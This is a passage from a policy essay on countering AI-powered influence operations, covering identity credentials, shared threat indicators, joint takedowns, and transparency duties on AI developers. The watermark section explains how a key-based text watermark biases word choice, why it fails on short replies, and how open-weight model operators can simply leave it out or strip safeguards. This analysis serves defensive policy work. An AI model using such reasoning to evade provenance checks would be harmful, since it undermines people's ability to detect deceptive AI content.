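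A less intrusive system would prove only that an account belongs to a unique person. A trusted body would check each person once and issue a digital credential, which a platform could verify without learning the holder's name. This would limit how many accounts one person could open, but people could still rent out their credentials. It also would not stop "cyborg" propaganda, because real people post it. A reasonable compromise would be to make verification optional and show verified users' posts to more people, though anonymous critics would then reach fewer people.

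### Shared indicators

Companies can also share the traces an operation leaves, such as its domains, account names and internet addresses. Meta publishes some of these on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where outside researchers can use them. Sharing traces is cheaper than checking everyone's identity and affects fewer innocent people.

Companies that share indicators can also spread errors. If one company wrongly lists a real activist's website, several others may block it, and the activist may not know where to appeal. IP addresses are especially risky because many unrelated people can share one. Companies could reduce the harm by stating how confident they are in each indicator, removing old ones and doing their own checks before acting. A published list also lets the campaign's operators see what they need to replace.

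Joint action by companies and police has worked well against fraud. In May 2026, Meta and its partners removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups in an operation against scam centres in Southeast Asia. Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet terminals, and Thai police arrested 63 people. Companies could cut off a Chinese operator's accounts and servers in the same way, but Chinese police are unlikely to arrest people working for their own government.

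### Duties on AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act and a California law have imposed new transparency duties on AI companies, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Companies must offer public tools for checking whether their systems created or edited a piece of content. Only some were complying when the news site Indicator tested them.

Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with a hidden pattern that depends on a secret key. In one common design for such a watermark, the key splits the possible next words into two halves before each word is chosen, and the model is more likely to pick from the half designated as favoured. Ordinary writing would contain about 50 percent favoured words, while marked writing might contain 60 percent. In a 1,000-word article, that means 600 favoured words instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-word comment,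 it means 12 instead of 10, and unmarked text would reach 12 about a quarter of the time. Such watermarks are therefore least useful for the short replies that agents write.

The technology blogger John Gruber objected that Anthropic's watermarking plan could make Claude's prose worse and lead people to mistake human writing for AI text. A bigger problem for stopping influence operations is that anyone running an open-weight model controls the software that picks each word, so they can leave the watermark out.

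Governments could require developers to make safeguards harder to remove, or forbid them to release the weights of capable models. Tougher safeguards would be worth having if they worked, but they would not stop a model from writing comments that look harmless. A ban would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and American or European law would have limited force over a Chinese company that published its models in China.

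A ban on new releases would also considerably hinder research on defence. Olejnik and colleagues and Orlando and colleagues both relied on open-weight models for their simulations. Other researchers can repeat such experiments on exactly the same model, even years later, without a company's permission. The models needed for this threat are small, cheap and already on many people's computers, so a ban would barely inconvenience the operators.
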